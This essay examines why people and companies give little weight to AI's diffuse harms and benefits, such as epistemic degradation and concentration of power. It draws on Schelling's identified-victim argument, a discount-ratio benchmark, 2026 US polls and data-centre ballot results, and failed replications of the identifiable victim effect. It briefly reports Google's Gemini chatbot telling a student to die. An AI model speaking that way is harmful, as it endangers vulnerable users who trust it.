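# Why citizens and firms discount the diffuse risks and benefits of AI

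## Diffuse harms and what it means to discount them

A diffuse effect is spread over so many people that each person's share is small, uncertain or hard to notice, though the total may be large. A concentrated effect falls heavily on one person or a few. Artificial intelligence (AI) has both kinds of effect. A chatbot that urges a user towards self-harm does concentrated harm. Two other harms that researchers associate with AI are diffuse. Epistemic degradation is a decline in a society's ability to produce, check and share reliable knowledge, and concentration of power is a shift of economic, political or military control towards a small group. Benefits can be diffuse too. If software helps a country's radiologists catch tumours a little earlier, some patients will live who would otherwise have died, and nobody will know which ones.

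*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes two incidents from November 2024 that involved Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, which threatened their revenue and press freedom. Alphabet had warned investors about the first type of risk in its filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission but never mentioned the second. Across 1,901 incidents, companies' filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 per cent of system failures (errors, malfunctions, attacks) but in only 2 per cent of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

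The numbers alone don't show that companies undervalue diffuse harms, because US law bases disclosure on what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a harm that falls on everyone may cost the company nothing. Showing that someone undervalues a harm requires knowing both what the harm is worth and how much weight that person gives it.

### Schelling's distinction

The modern discussion starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and predicted that strangers would swamp the post office with coins for her. But if people heard that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate and preventable deaths would rise by a barely perceptible amount, he thought "not many will drop a tear or reach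 for their checkbooks" (quoted in Żuradzki 2018, *The normative significance of identifiability*).

The girl is an identified victim, a particular person known to be harmed, even if nothing else about that person is known. The future hospital patients are statistical victims, people who will be harmed according to a rate or forecast but whom nobody can point to. People reportedly tend to help or care more about identified victims than statistical ones, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. In one real case, people sent more than 700,000 dollars to the family of Jessica McClure, a toddler who had fallen into a well in Texas. Small and Loewenstein (2003) argue in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* that this money could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care.

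Doctors can identify some statistical victims later, such as the one child in a thousand for whom a vaccine fails. Żuradzki reserves the term "statistical" for cases in which no later inquiry could identify the people affected. After a mass vaccination, for example, there is plausibly no fact about which children would have died without it. The same seems true of lives saved by a small improvement in medical software, so the people who benefit cannot come forward even afterwards.

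Whether an effect is diffuse and whether its victims are statistical are separate questions. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, gives the standard example. A cut in air pollution lowers the risk of early death by one in 500,000 for each of a million residents. Each resident gains almost nothing, but the city can expect two fewer deaths. The benefit is diffuse beforehand but concentrated afterwards in the two people who would otherwise have died. A two-dollar overcharge on a million phone bills is also diffuse, but the phone company can identify every victim, and each loses only two dollars.

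### The benchmark and the discount ratio

Discounting, as used here, means giving an effect less weight in a decision than a stated benchmark says it deserves. (It has nothing to do with the discounting of future money.) The simplest benchmark is the expected harm added up over everyone affected:

$$B = \sum_i p_i \, h_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that person $i$ suffers the harm and $h_i$ is how bad it would be for that person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), probability times severity became the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines after an influential 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. The same sum applies to benefits, with gains in place of harms.

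If $W$ is the weight that a person, firm or government actually gives the effect, in the same units, then the discount ratio is

$$D = \frac{W}{B}$$

A ratio of 1 means the effect gets the full weight the benchmark assigns it. A ratio of 0.1 means it gets a tenth of that weight, and a ratio above 1 means it gets more.

Military planning provides an example of a ratio of zero. In 1950 analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the US Air Force, used hundreds of equations to design a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. As Banzhaf recounts, they gave no weight to the lives of aircrews, which they saw no way to quantify, and so they recommended swarms of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The Air Force, many of whose leaders had been pilots, was furious. Leaving the lives out had the same effect as valuing them at zero, though nobody at RAND thought the crews were worthless. A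 society's shared stock of reliable knowledge has no obvious value to enter in such a calculation either.

The same history shows how to infer $W$ from behaviour. Jack Carlson, Schelling's doctoral student and a former fighter pilot, studied the Air Force's spending on an ejection capsule for one of its bombers. He started from the initial design estimate of 80 million dollars, allowed for overruns and upkeep, and assumed that the capsule would save one to three lives a year. He calculated that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at at least 1.17 million to 9 million dollars. Schelling then argued that the relevant weight was what the lower risk was worth to the people who might die. If each resident of Banzhaf's city would pay 10 dollars for the cleaner air, the million residents would together pay 10 million dollars for two expected lives, or 5 million per life.

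Measuring $h_i$ is harder for AI's social effects than for bombers or smog. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over five years. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The experts placed power centralization and false information among the five most severe risks. But Saeri and colleagues concede that their categories of harm may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. An error of that size in $h_i$ would make the discount ratio wrong by a factor of a hundred.

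### Fifty million people and two dollars

Suppose that 50 million people each lose an expected 2 dollars, and that one named person loses 1 million dollars for certain. The diffuse loss totals an expected 100 million dollars, so on the benchmark it deserves a hundred times as much weight as the named person's loss.

Suppose a government is willing to spend 1 million dollars to prevent either harm. The ratio of spending to harm is then 1 for the named person and 0.01 for the 50 million. In real decisions, we can often measure only the relative weight given to two harms, but that is enough to compare them. If newspapers give both stories equal space, the diffuse loss gets a hundredth as much coverage per dollar of harm as the named person's loss.

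The named person will nonetheless get most of the attention, for reasons that Small and Loewenstein set out, drawing on earlier work by Loewenstein and Karen Jenni. One person's ruin is vivid, and it is certain, while the other losses are only expected. It has already happened, so people can ask who is to blame. The named person is also the whole of the group affected, while each person who loses two dollars is one of a very large group. Experiments have supported these explanations unevenly. Most of the 50 million may never notice their loss, and the few who do have little to complain about.

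An expected loss of 2 dollars per person could mean that everyone loses exactly 2 dollars, or that everyone has a one-in-500,000 chance of losing a million dollars. In the second case, about a hundred people will suffer the same loss as the named person. The benchmark gives both cases the same total, but many philosophers would not.

### What is open to dispute in the benchmark

The easiest objection is that equal dollars are not equal harms, since a million-dollar loss can bankrupt a person and a two-dollar loss changes nothing. For the two cases to be equally bad, each dollar the named person loses would have to hurt a hundred times as much as each dollar the others lose. That is conceivable for someone left destitute, but less so for someone with savings to spare. The objection does not apply to the lottery version, where each of the hundred losers is hurt as badly as the named person.

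A more radical view denies that trivial harms add up at all. Under partial aggregation, as the philosopher Tomi Francis describes it, many somewhat less serious harms can outweigh a serious one, but no number of trivial harms can. If everyone loses 2 dollars, someone who holds this view can justify helping the named person instead. But Francis argues that it is sometimes right to prevent a small risk that a great many people will suffer serious harms rather than the certain suffering of a few. Whether a diffuse harm can be dismissed therefore depends largely on whether it consists of trivial harms or small risks of serious ones. Someone who sees a decline in reliable news as a billion small annoyances can dismiss it, but someone who sees it as a slightly higher chance of a stolen election or a botched response to an epidemic cannot.

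Special duties to identified people raise a different problem. Żuradzki illustrates this with a virus that will kill a million children unless a health service uses one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second cures completely, but each child has a one-in-1,000 risk that it fails and the child dies. The philosopher Johann Frick holds that a policy should be justifiable to each person given what the decision-maker knows beforehand. Every child would sensibly prefer the small risk, so on this view the second vaccine is right, though about 1,000 children will die. But if doctors already know which 1,000 children carry a gene that makes the second vaccine fail, those children can object that they are being sent to certain death, and on Frick's account the first vaccine becomes the right one, even though the expected number of deaths from the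 second is the same.

Żuradzki rejects this. If doctors could find the gene only with a test, the right policy would depend on the price of the test, and perhaps on whether officials chose to look for the gene. It is also unclear why an official should save fewer people merely because some of them are listed by name or number in a file.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, offers a narrower defence. In one example, someone must either fire a revolver, loaded with one round in six chambers, at a person or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The expected deaths are equal. Zameska would destroy the box, because the person in front of the gun certainly exists and is owed a justification, whereas the box may be empty. This reasoning favours identified people only to the extent that identifying them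 shows that there is a victim. If 50 million people each face an independent one-in-500,000 risk, there will almost certainly be victims, so the argument gives hardly any reason to discount their losses. Otsuka (2015), in *Risking Life and Limb*, reaches a similar result more directly, arguing that what should count is the chance that someone will suffer the harm, whoever it is.

Appeals to fairness can favor either identified or unidentified people. Norman Daniels, a philosopher of health policy, argued that a person facing certain death has a stronger claim than people who share a risk among them. Żuradzki replies with a case in which five people will die unless someone either rescues Anthony or rescues one of the other four, chosen by chance. If chances of survival are goods to share out fairly, spreading them over four people looks fairer than giving everything to Anthony, which favors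 the unidentified. Stefánsson, in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, argues that extra survival chances matter less the more chance a person already has. This would justify saving identified people over a somewhat greater number of statistical ones, which is far short of a hundred times as many. Others appeal to community solidarity instead of individual claims. *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue* (2015) finds that approach more promising, but of limited use in dividing up health budgets.

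Decision theorists speak of risk when probabilities are available and of uncertainty when they are not, and most of AI's effects on society fall under uncertainty. Hammitt (2020) judges that reducing a risk is plausibly more valuable when the risk is dreaded, uncertain, catastrophic or ambiguous. Aversion to uncertainty would then raise the weight that AI's diffuse harms deserve. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* records the objection that expected-value calculations may give implausible weight to tiny probabilities of astronomically bad outcomes. A person who rejects the calculation in such cases hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

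Several reasonable moral views could explain a measured ratio of 0.5, but a ratio of 0.01 is much harder to justify unless the harm to each person is trivial.

### Concern, priority and action

Research on AI measures at least three different things as the weight people "actually give" an effect. Concern is how much people say they worry about an issue considered alone. Priority is how much weight they give the issue when it competes with others, for example in deciding how to vote. Action is what people and firms do, such as voting, buying and spending.

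A person can be concerned about a harm without giving it priority or acting on it. A Massachusetts resident in Schelling's example may worry sincerely about the hospitals, rank them below crime and schools when choosing a governor, and then vote against the sales tax. People can express concern about any number of problems without giving anything up, so a high level of concern in a survey cannot yield a discount ratio. Ranking priorities requires a comparison, so it gives at least a relative weight. Action shows what people will give up, but it also depends on other things, such as how much the remedy costs and whether they expect it to work.

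*Unmitigated?* (2026) estimates how many companies acknowledge particular AI risks. This is close to a measure of concern, because acknowledging a risk may take only a sentence, and a company that does so has not necessarily spent anything on reducing the harm. Experts put the likelihood of severe or catastrophic harm at 51.9 per cent for false information and 39.4 per cent for discrimination. Among the world's 1,000 largest companies, an estimated 8.8 per cent acknowledged the risk of false information and 18.5 per cent the risk of discrimination, though the uncertainty ranges of these two estimates just overlap. The gap is wider among the top 100 companies, at 16 per cent for false information and 41 per cent for discrimination.

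### Errors and incentives

Explanations for a low ratio are of two kinds. The first is that people misjudge harms. They feel for the girl but not for the patients, fail to register the difference between a thousand victims and a million, or treat a distant effect as unreal. The second is that the person deciding does not bear the harm or cannot prevent it alone, so the neglect would continue even if everyone judged perfectly.

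The 50 million people illustrate the second family. Even if they all knew that the total was 100 million dollars, writing to a legislator would take more than 2 dollars' worth of each person's time, and each could hope that others would write, which economists call free-riding. The person who lost a million dollars would hire a lawyer. Something similar holds for those who build and deploy AI. Saeri and colleagues found that experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for addressing them. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose some discrimination and privacy incidents because the people harmed can hold them to account, whereas no single person can do so when a harm falls on everyone. An executive could rank false information as the gravest AI risk in the world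 and still lawfully leave it out of the filing.

Both families can apply to the same harm. Societies may protect people less against rare, large catastrophes than against frequent small accidents. A paper by Marc Lipsitch, Nicholas Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, as summarised by the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, attributes this partly to the difficulty of estimating low probabilities and partly to incentives that make neglect rational.

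A mistake about the total harm and a weak incentive to act need different remedies. Telling people that their two-dollar losses add up to $100 million corrects any mistake they made about the total, but it leaves their incentive unchanged. A class action changes that incentive by pooling the 50 million claims into one lawsuit, even if most claimants never learn the total.

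## What polls and votes show about the weight citizens give AI's effects on society

Both kinds of explanation assume that citizens give AI's diffuse effects too little weight, which can be checked against polls and votes in the United States. Most Americans say AI worries them, and more expect it to harm society than to harm them personally. But almost all of them care more about something else when they choose candidates. In one poll after the November 2026 midterm elections, 1 per cent of voters named AI as what drove their vote. In the same elections, opponents of data centres (the buildings that house the computers AI runs on) won 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

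### Harm to society and harm to oneself

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. Looking 20 years ahead, 40 per cent expected AI to affect society negatively and 16 per cent positively. For their own lives, the figures were 31 and 23 per cent. The rest expected an equal mix or were unsure. The balance was 24 points negative for society but only 8 points negative for the respondents themselves. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic on both counts, with 48 per cent expecting harm to society and 37 per cent harm to themselves. These answers suggest that people also take notice of harms they do not feel themselves.

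Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook (1984) described a similar split in *The Mass Media and Judgments of Risk*, arguing that people judge risks to society and risks to themselves separately. News reports about burglary, for example, may convince readers that it is a serious national problem but do much less to convince them that someone will break into their own house. Researchers call this the impersonal impact of the media. People seem to judge their own risk more by what has happened to them and to people they know.

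A related finding is comparative optimism, the tendency to rate one's own risk below that of similar people. In a 1980 study by the psychologist Neil Weinstein, students on average thought themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer various misfortunes, which may be true of any one student but cannot be true of the class as a whole.

In polls, more people expect AI to reduce jobs in general than fear losing their own. In March 2026, 70 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities in general, while 30 per cent feared that it would make their own job obsolete, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). A year earlier the figures were 56 and 21 per cent. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the 21 per cent as a share of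 workers, so the two percentages probably describe slightly different groups.

These polls cannot establish whether the 40-point gap reflects comparative optimism. If AI eliminated one job in five, everybody could correctly say that there would be fewer jobs, and four workers in five could correctly expect to keep theirs. To detect optimism, a pollster would have to ask each worker what share of jobs like theirs will vanish and how likely their own is to vanish, then compare the averages.

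The trend fits the idea of impersonal impact only loosely, because whatever changed people's view of the economy also changed their view of their own jobs. Over the year the general expectation rose by 14 points and the personal fear by 9, but the personal fear started from a lower level, so it grew by more than two-fifths, compared with a quarter for the general expectation.

The gap between people's worry for society and for themselves also depends on the question. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent in the same March poll said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That is far above the 31 per cent in Pew's survey, perhaps because Pew let people answer "equally positive and negative", which 27 per cent did about their own lives. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy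 negatively than positively* (2026) reports that in an Economist/YouGov poll two months later, Americans were pessimistic about AI's effect on the economy but split about its effect on their own lives. People were not more worried for themselves than for everyone else in any of these polls, so disbelief in harm to society cannot be what holds citizens back.

### What the concern is about

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said "too fast", and eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52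 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

Most of these questions are about AI in general, though, and a person can worry about AI without worrying about its diffuse effects. In Pew's February survey, 71 per cent expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Some of them may have been thinking of identity theft, which has a victim who will notice. Few of the questions are directly about epistemic degradation or concentration of power, so the polls are good evidence of concern about AI but weaker evidence of concern about those two harms.

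None of these questions includes a price that respondents would have to pay. Quinnipiac's September poll comes closest. In it, 86 per cent of 1,202 adults supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI's development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), but slower development is not a direct expense for respondents.

Economists would instead ask about willingness to pay. They might ask how much extra tax a respondent would accept for a policy that lowers the respondent's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe this year by one in a thousand. By the method Schelling proposed, someone who would pay at most 100 dollars values the risk at 100,000 dollars per life, a fiftieth of the 5 million dollars per life in the earlier example of a city with cleaner air. Such an answer would supply the weight $W$ in the discount ratio,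 at least for a harm measured in deaths.

### Where AI ranks among other issues

AI ranks much lower as a voting priority. EconoTimes reports that in another AP-NORC poll, of 1,119 adults in October, 85 per cent named the economy among the most important issues in their vote, 84 per cent the cost of living, 69 per cent health care, 64 per cent the war with Iran and 35 per cent AI.

Gallup's October ranking of issues for registered voters was similar at the top, with the economy, health care and the Iran war first (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Half of registered voters called the economy "extremely important", and half said the same of health care, apparently in the same poll (Khatib, 2026, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices*). EconoTimes gives Gallup's figure for data-centre construction as 30 per cent.

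A third of voters is a lot, but respondents to these polls could call as many issues important as they liked. AI's share collapses when they have to choose:

- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran in late May and early June, 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.
- In July, Pew asked registered voters which one issue they would most like candidates for Congress to talk about. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, list every answer that at least 4 per cent of voters gave, and AI is not on the list.
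- Gallup regularly asks Americans, without offering any options, what the country's most important problem is. In Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), the category "advancement of computers/technology" never rises above 1 per cent between January and July.
- After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote. AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent", its founder Brent Buchanan told a *Newsweek* webinar, as Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports.

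The polls differ in date, sample and wording, so a gap of a few points between them means little, but a fall from 35 per cent to 1 per cent is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

Gallup's categories may hide some worry about AI, since a worker who fears losing a job to software may well answer "unemployment". But that answer drew between 1 and 3 per cent over the same months, and even counting all of it as worry about AI would leave AI far below the government and poor leadership, which 28 per cent named in July.

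Voters give some diffuse problems much more weight than others. Environmental problems, including climate change, also stayed at or below 1 per cent on Gallup's question. Democracy is a widely shared good too, but in a Pew poll of 3,917 registered voters, 73 per cent called its future important to their vote, compared with 68 per cent for health care (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). Democracy may differ from AI in that the two parties have been fighting over it for years.

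Believing that AI is very dangerous seems to do little to make voters treat it as a priority. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25 per cent of all voters thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2 per cent who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought it likely. About one in 18 of the other voters ranked AI that high. The published figures are rounded, so the two rates are practically indistinguishable.

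### Whether the low ranking is a mistake

Voters in 2026 had good reasons to put other issues ahead of AI. Energy prices had risen 20.4 per cent in a year, according to Khatib, and the country was at war. Members of the House of Representatives serve for two years, while Pew asked about AI's effects over 20 years. A voter can think that AI will do more damage in the long run and still reasonably base their vote in this election on prices.

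There is also a less obvious reason, which has to do with what a vote can express. Suppose that a voter compares candidates A and B by adding up the issues:

$$U_A - U_B = \sum_k w_k \,(x_{kA} - x_{kB})$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight the voter gives issue $k$, and $x_{kA}$ and $x_{kB}$ are how well the voter expects candidates A and B to handle it. If the voter sees no difference between the candidates on AI, the AI term is zero no matter how large its weight is. A poll about what drove people's votes therefore measures the weight multiplied by the perceived difference.

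Many voters saw no difference between the parties on AI. In Pew's July poll, 22 per cent of adults agreed with the Democrats on AI policy, 23 per cent with the Republicans and 51 per cent with neither party. The next-highest share for "neither" among the poll's 12 policy areas was 33 per cent, for the budget deficit. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

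This is a good defence of the 1 per cent in Cygnal's poll but a weaker one of the results from The Argument and Gallup, because voters can call something a top issue or the country's most important problem without expecting any candidate to solve it.

The priorities of the quarter of voters who think extinction likely but rank other issues higher are the hardest to defend. Even if "likely" meant only a one-in-ten chance, the expected toll would be more than 800 million deaths, which is far worse than any rise in petrol prices. These voters may think extinction is centuries away or that nobody can prevent it, and they may also have chosen the word "likely" without much thought.

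Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. That fits their account, but it might also be that people support a ban wherever they think the threat is real, which would be sensible.

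People's behaviour also seems at odds with their stated worries about AI. In Pew's February survey, 49 per cent of adults used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, and people who use AI often distrust it. Among heavy users in a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 34 per cent viewed AI negatively and 23 per cent positively. Light users were more negative, with 47 per cent viewing it negatively and 15 per cent positively, and were about as negative as non-users.

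This is not necessarily inconsistent. A commuter can drive to work every day and still vote for a congestion charge. Likewise, someone who gives up a chatbot loses all its benefits but barely reduces the harm to society. In Pew's survey, 30 per cent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 28 per cent said chatbots helped keep them informed, while 5 per cent in each case said chatbots hurt.

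People can also accept AI in one role and reject it in another. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72 per cent of adults had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, suggests that people adopt AI because it is useful or convenient, or because others expect them to. So a person's use of a product is poor evidence of how much weight they give its effects on everyone else.

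### Forty of forty-one

Voters could act more directly on 3 November. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 21 of the 41 data-centre measures were in Ohio and seven were in Illinois. Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centres, and four more banned those using over 25 megawatts. One Wisconsin community now requires voter approval for any development costing more than 450 million dollars.

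According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 proposals that would have supported building them. The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for data centres and other industrial developments. Some of the measures, in Illinois and New Jersey, were only advisory.

Many of the effects of AI data centres were local and easy to see. Residents complained about electricity bills, land use, water consumption and the small number of jobs, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* also mentions noise and falling property values. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 65 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of these, 72 per cent cited electricity costs and 64 per cent water use,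 according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). By September opposition had reached 72 per cent. The centres also bring tax revenue and investment, but voters evidently did not think this enough.

On this reading, the votes are weak evidence of how citizens weigh AI's diffuse harms. The noise and the loss of land fall on one town, while the benefits of extra computing power go to AI users everywhere. A town that refuses a data centre gives up some tax revenue but almost none of its access to AI, because the company can build somewhere else. One would expect people to reject a concentrated harm like this when they have the power to stop it.

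But some voters seem to have been voting on AI itself. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Some remained unpersuaded after hearing that data centres also support satellite navigation and Netflix. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac said that public acceptance of AI is tested when it gets a physical location. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry less about anything specific that AI was doing than about a world that was changing faster and slipping out of their control. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought anxiety about AI affected people's views of data centres, but warned against dismissing complaints about bills and water as irrational.

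Vote totals cannot separate voters' concerns about their bills from their views of AI. One clue would be how the same communities treat other large developments. Harwood's review, which covered industrial developments in general, failed, while the Wisconsin rule, which covers developments in general, passed. Two cases are too few to settle the matter. That would take a survey asking people who voted on these measures about both their bills and their views of AI.

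The 41 communities do not represent the country, because such measures probably reach the ballot mostly where opponents have already organised. Mamo cautions against reading them as a national mandate, since some places want the investment. But national polling also shows opposition to local data centres. In the Pew poll that Kiley and colleagues describe, 61 per cent of voters said they disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, and 8 per cent said they liked them. Republicans were less hostile than Democrats, but 44 per cent of them still disliked such officials and 14 per cent liked them.

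Cygnal's 1 per cent is compatible with the 40 victories because a local measure has only one term in the formula above. A voter who gives data centres a tiny weight will still vote against them when the measure concerns nothing else. Where the vote is binding, it also takes effect without the help of politicians whom the voter distrusts. The answers in Cygnal's poll also depended heavily on the question. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

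Citizens, then, discount AI's effects much more by giving them low priority than by doubting them. Their concern is already high, so experiments that raise it further may do little to move AI up their ranking of issues. Asking voters about AI on its own can reveal preferences that an election for Congress conceals.

Politicians who look only at priorities will miss those preferences. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, 93 per cent expected inflation and the cost of living to be among voters' top three issues, and 6 per cent expected AI or data centres to be. The staff were right about what would decide the election, but their forecast did not show how many constituents wanted AI companies restrained.

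## Named victims and large numbers

A popular explanation for the low priority of diffuse harms is that people feel for individuals but not for numbers. This combines the identifiable victim effect with scope insensitivity, which means that concern or willingness to pay grows much more slowly than the number of people affected. Early experiments supported both, but the identifiable victim effect mostly disappeared in replications with larger samples. Scope insensitivity has held up better. Named victims may still matter in courts, newsrooms and legislatures, a possibility that can be examined through the deaths of two teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

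### From a name to a donation

The usual explanation of the identifiable victim effect is that donors who learn the victim is a particular person can picture that person vividly, and the distress or sympathy they then feel moves them to give. Statistics don't stir the same feeling because nobody can picture three million hungry children. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, add that people see an individual, but not a group, as a coherent unit, and so take in more about one child than about eight.

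Testing the effect of identification alone is hard, because almost anything that identifies a victim also describes the victim. A photograph shows that a girl is young and poor, and donors may be responding to that. Small and Loewenstein avoided the problem by telling donors nothing about the victims. In their laboratory experiment, 76 students each received 10 dollars in tokens, and half of each group then lost the money by drawing the wrong card. Those who kept their money could share it with someone who had lost theirs and whom they knew only by a number. Students who drew the number before deciding how much to share gave 3.42 dollars on average, and those who drew it afterwards gave 2.12 dollars. The proportion who gave nothing was about the same in both cases. However, Small and Loewenstein assigned whole sessions, rather than individual students, to each version, so one or two unusually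 generous sessions could have widened the gap.

A later experiment tested the idea on the public in Pittsburgh. 234 people earned 5 dollars for filling in a survey and read a letter asking for money to build a house for a poor family. The letter described four families. In one version the charity, Habitat for Humanity, had already chosen which family would get the house, and in the other it was about to choose. Neither version revealed which family. People gave an average of 2.93 dollars when the charity had chosen and 2.33 dollars when it had not, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

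*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports one of the most cited experiments on the effect. The researchers paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to complete a survey, then invited them to donate to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and saw her photograph. Others read statistics, for example that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. Those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for those who read the statistics.

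Half of the 121 participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The lesson narrowed the gap in donations, but only by reducing what people gave to Rokia. Those who had read it gave an average of 1.36 dollars after reading about her and 1.26 after reading the statistics. In another experiment, with 159 people, those who read only Rokia's story gave 2.38 dollars on average, while those who also saw the statistics gave 1.43. Small and colleagues concluded that thinking analytically weakens sympathy for one child without creating sympathy for millions. Yet people who read about Rokia had not reported significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics, so the experiment gave little direct evidence that feeling explained the gap.

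Kogut and Ritov separated the effect of a name and face from the effect of there being only one victim. They told students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem that either one sick child or eight would die unless donors raised 1.5 million shekels for a drug. Some students also learned the children's ages, names or faces. In a study of 112 students, offers for a single child averaged 52.9 shekels with a name and photograph and 36.1 without. For eight children, they averaged 29.9 with names and photographs and 45.4 without. Students also reported more distress about the single identified child than about the unidentified child or either group of eight. When 78 other students could give real money, donations averaged 6.37 shekels for one identified child and 3.22 for a group of eight.

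Each version had only about 28 students, and the typical spread in offers was larger than the average offer, so a few generous students could shift the result. The averages were also erratic in an earlier study of 247 students. Adding only the child's age to the story cut the average offer for one child from 47 shekels to 26, and adding a name as well raised it to 73.

### Attempts to repeat the experiments

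In 2016, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification accounted for about 0.25 per cent of the variation in helping. The largest experiment, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

Even the correlation of 0.05 was probably too high, because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, and an average of published results therefore tends to exaggerate an effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the pooled results, found evidence of this publication bias, and estimated the true correlation at 0.002. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

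The same three researchers also repeated the Rokia experiment with some changes. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists theirs as the only replication attempt and records it as failed. Identifying the victim explained 0.0 per cent of the variation in responses (confidence interval 0.0 to 0.3 per cent), compared with 6 per cent in the original experiment. The upper end of that interval corresponds to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation between the two groups.

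Changes in wording or setting could explain one failure, but other teams have tried different methods. In 2019 researchers put a version of Kogut and Ritov's question to 2,003 Americans and kept 1,835 responses under exclusion rules set in advance. Participants imagined that they had just earned 5 dollars and said how much they would give towards a 500,000-dollar drug. Neither names and photographs nor the number of children made a detectable difference to offers, distress or sympathy. Participants did offer less for Russian children than for American children. However, the Americans could offer at most 5 dollars and offered about 3 on average, whereas the Israeli students could name any sum, so the limit may have hidden a small effect.

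In *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023) used real payments to test whether people are more generous to identified children. The study was a registered report, meaning that the journal agreed to publish it before anyone knew the results. In two experiments, 3,671 participants chose between an option that paid them more and one that gave more to a child in need. The first experiment was modelled on Small and Loewenstein's, with the child chosen either before or after the participant decided. The second gave some participants the child's name, age, gender, nationality and photograph. In both experiments, participants who knew what each option would do for the child were no more generous to identified children than to unidentified ones.

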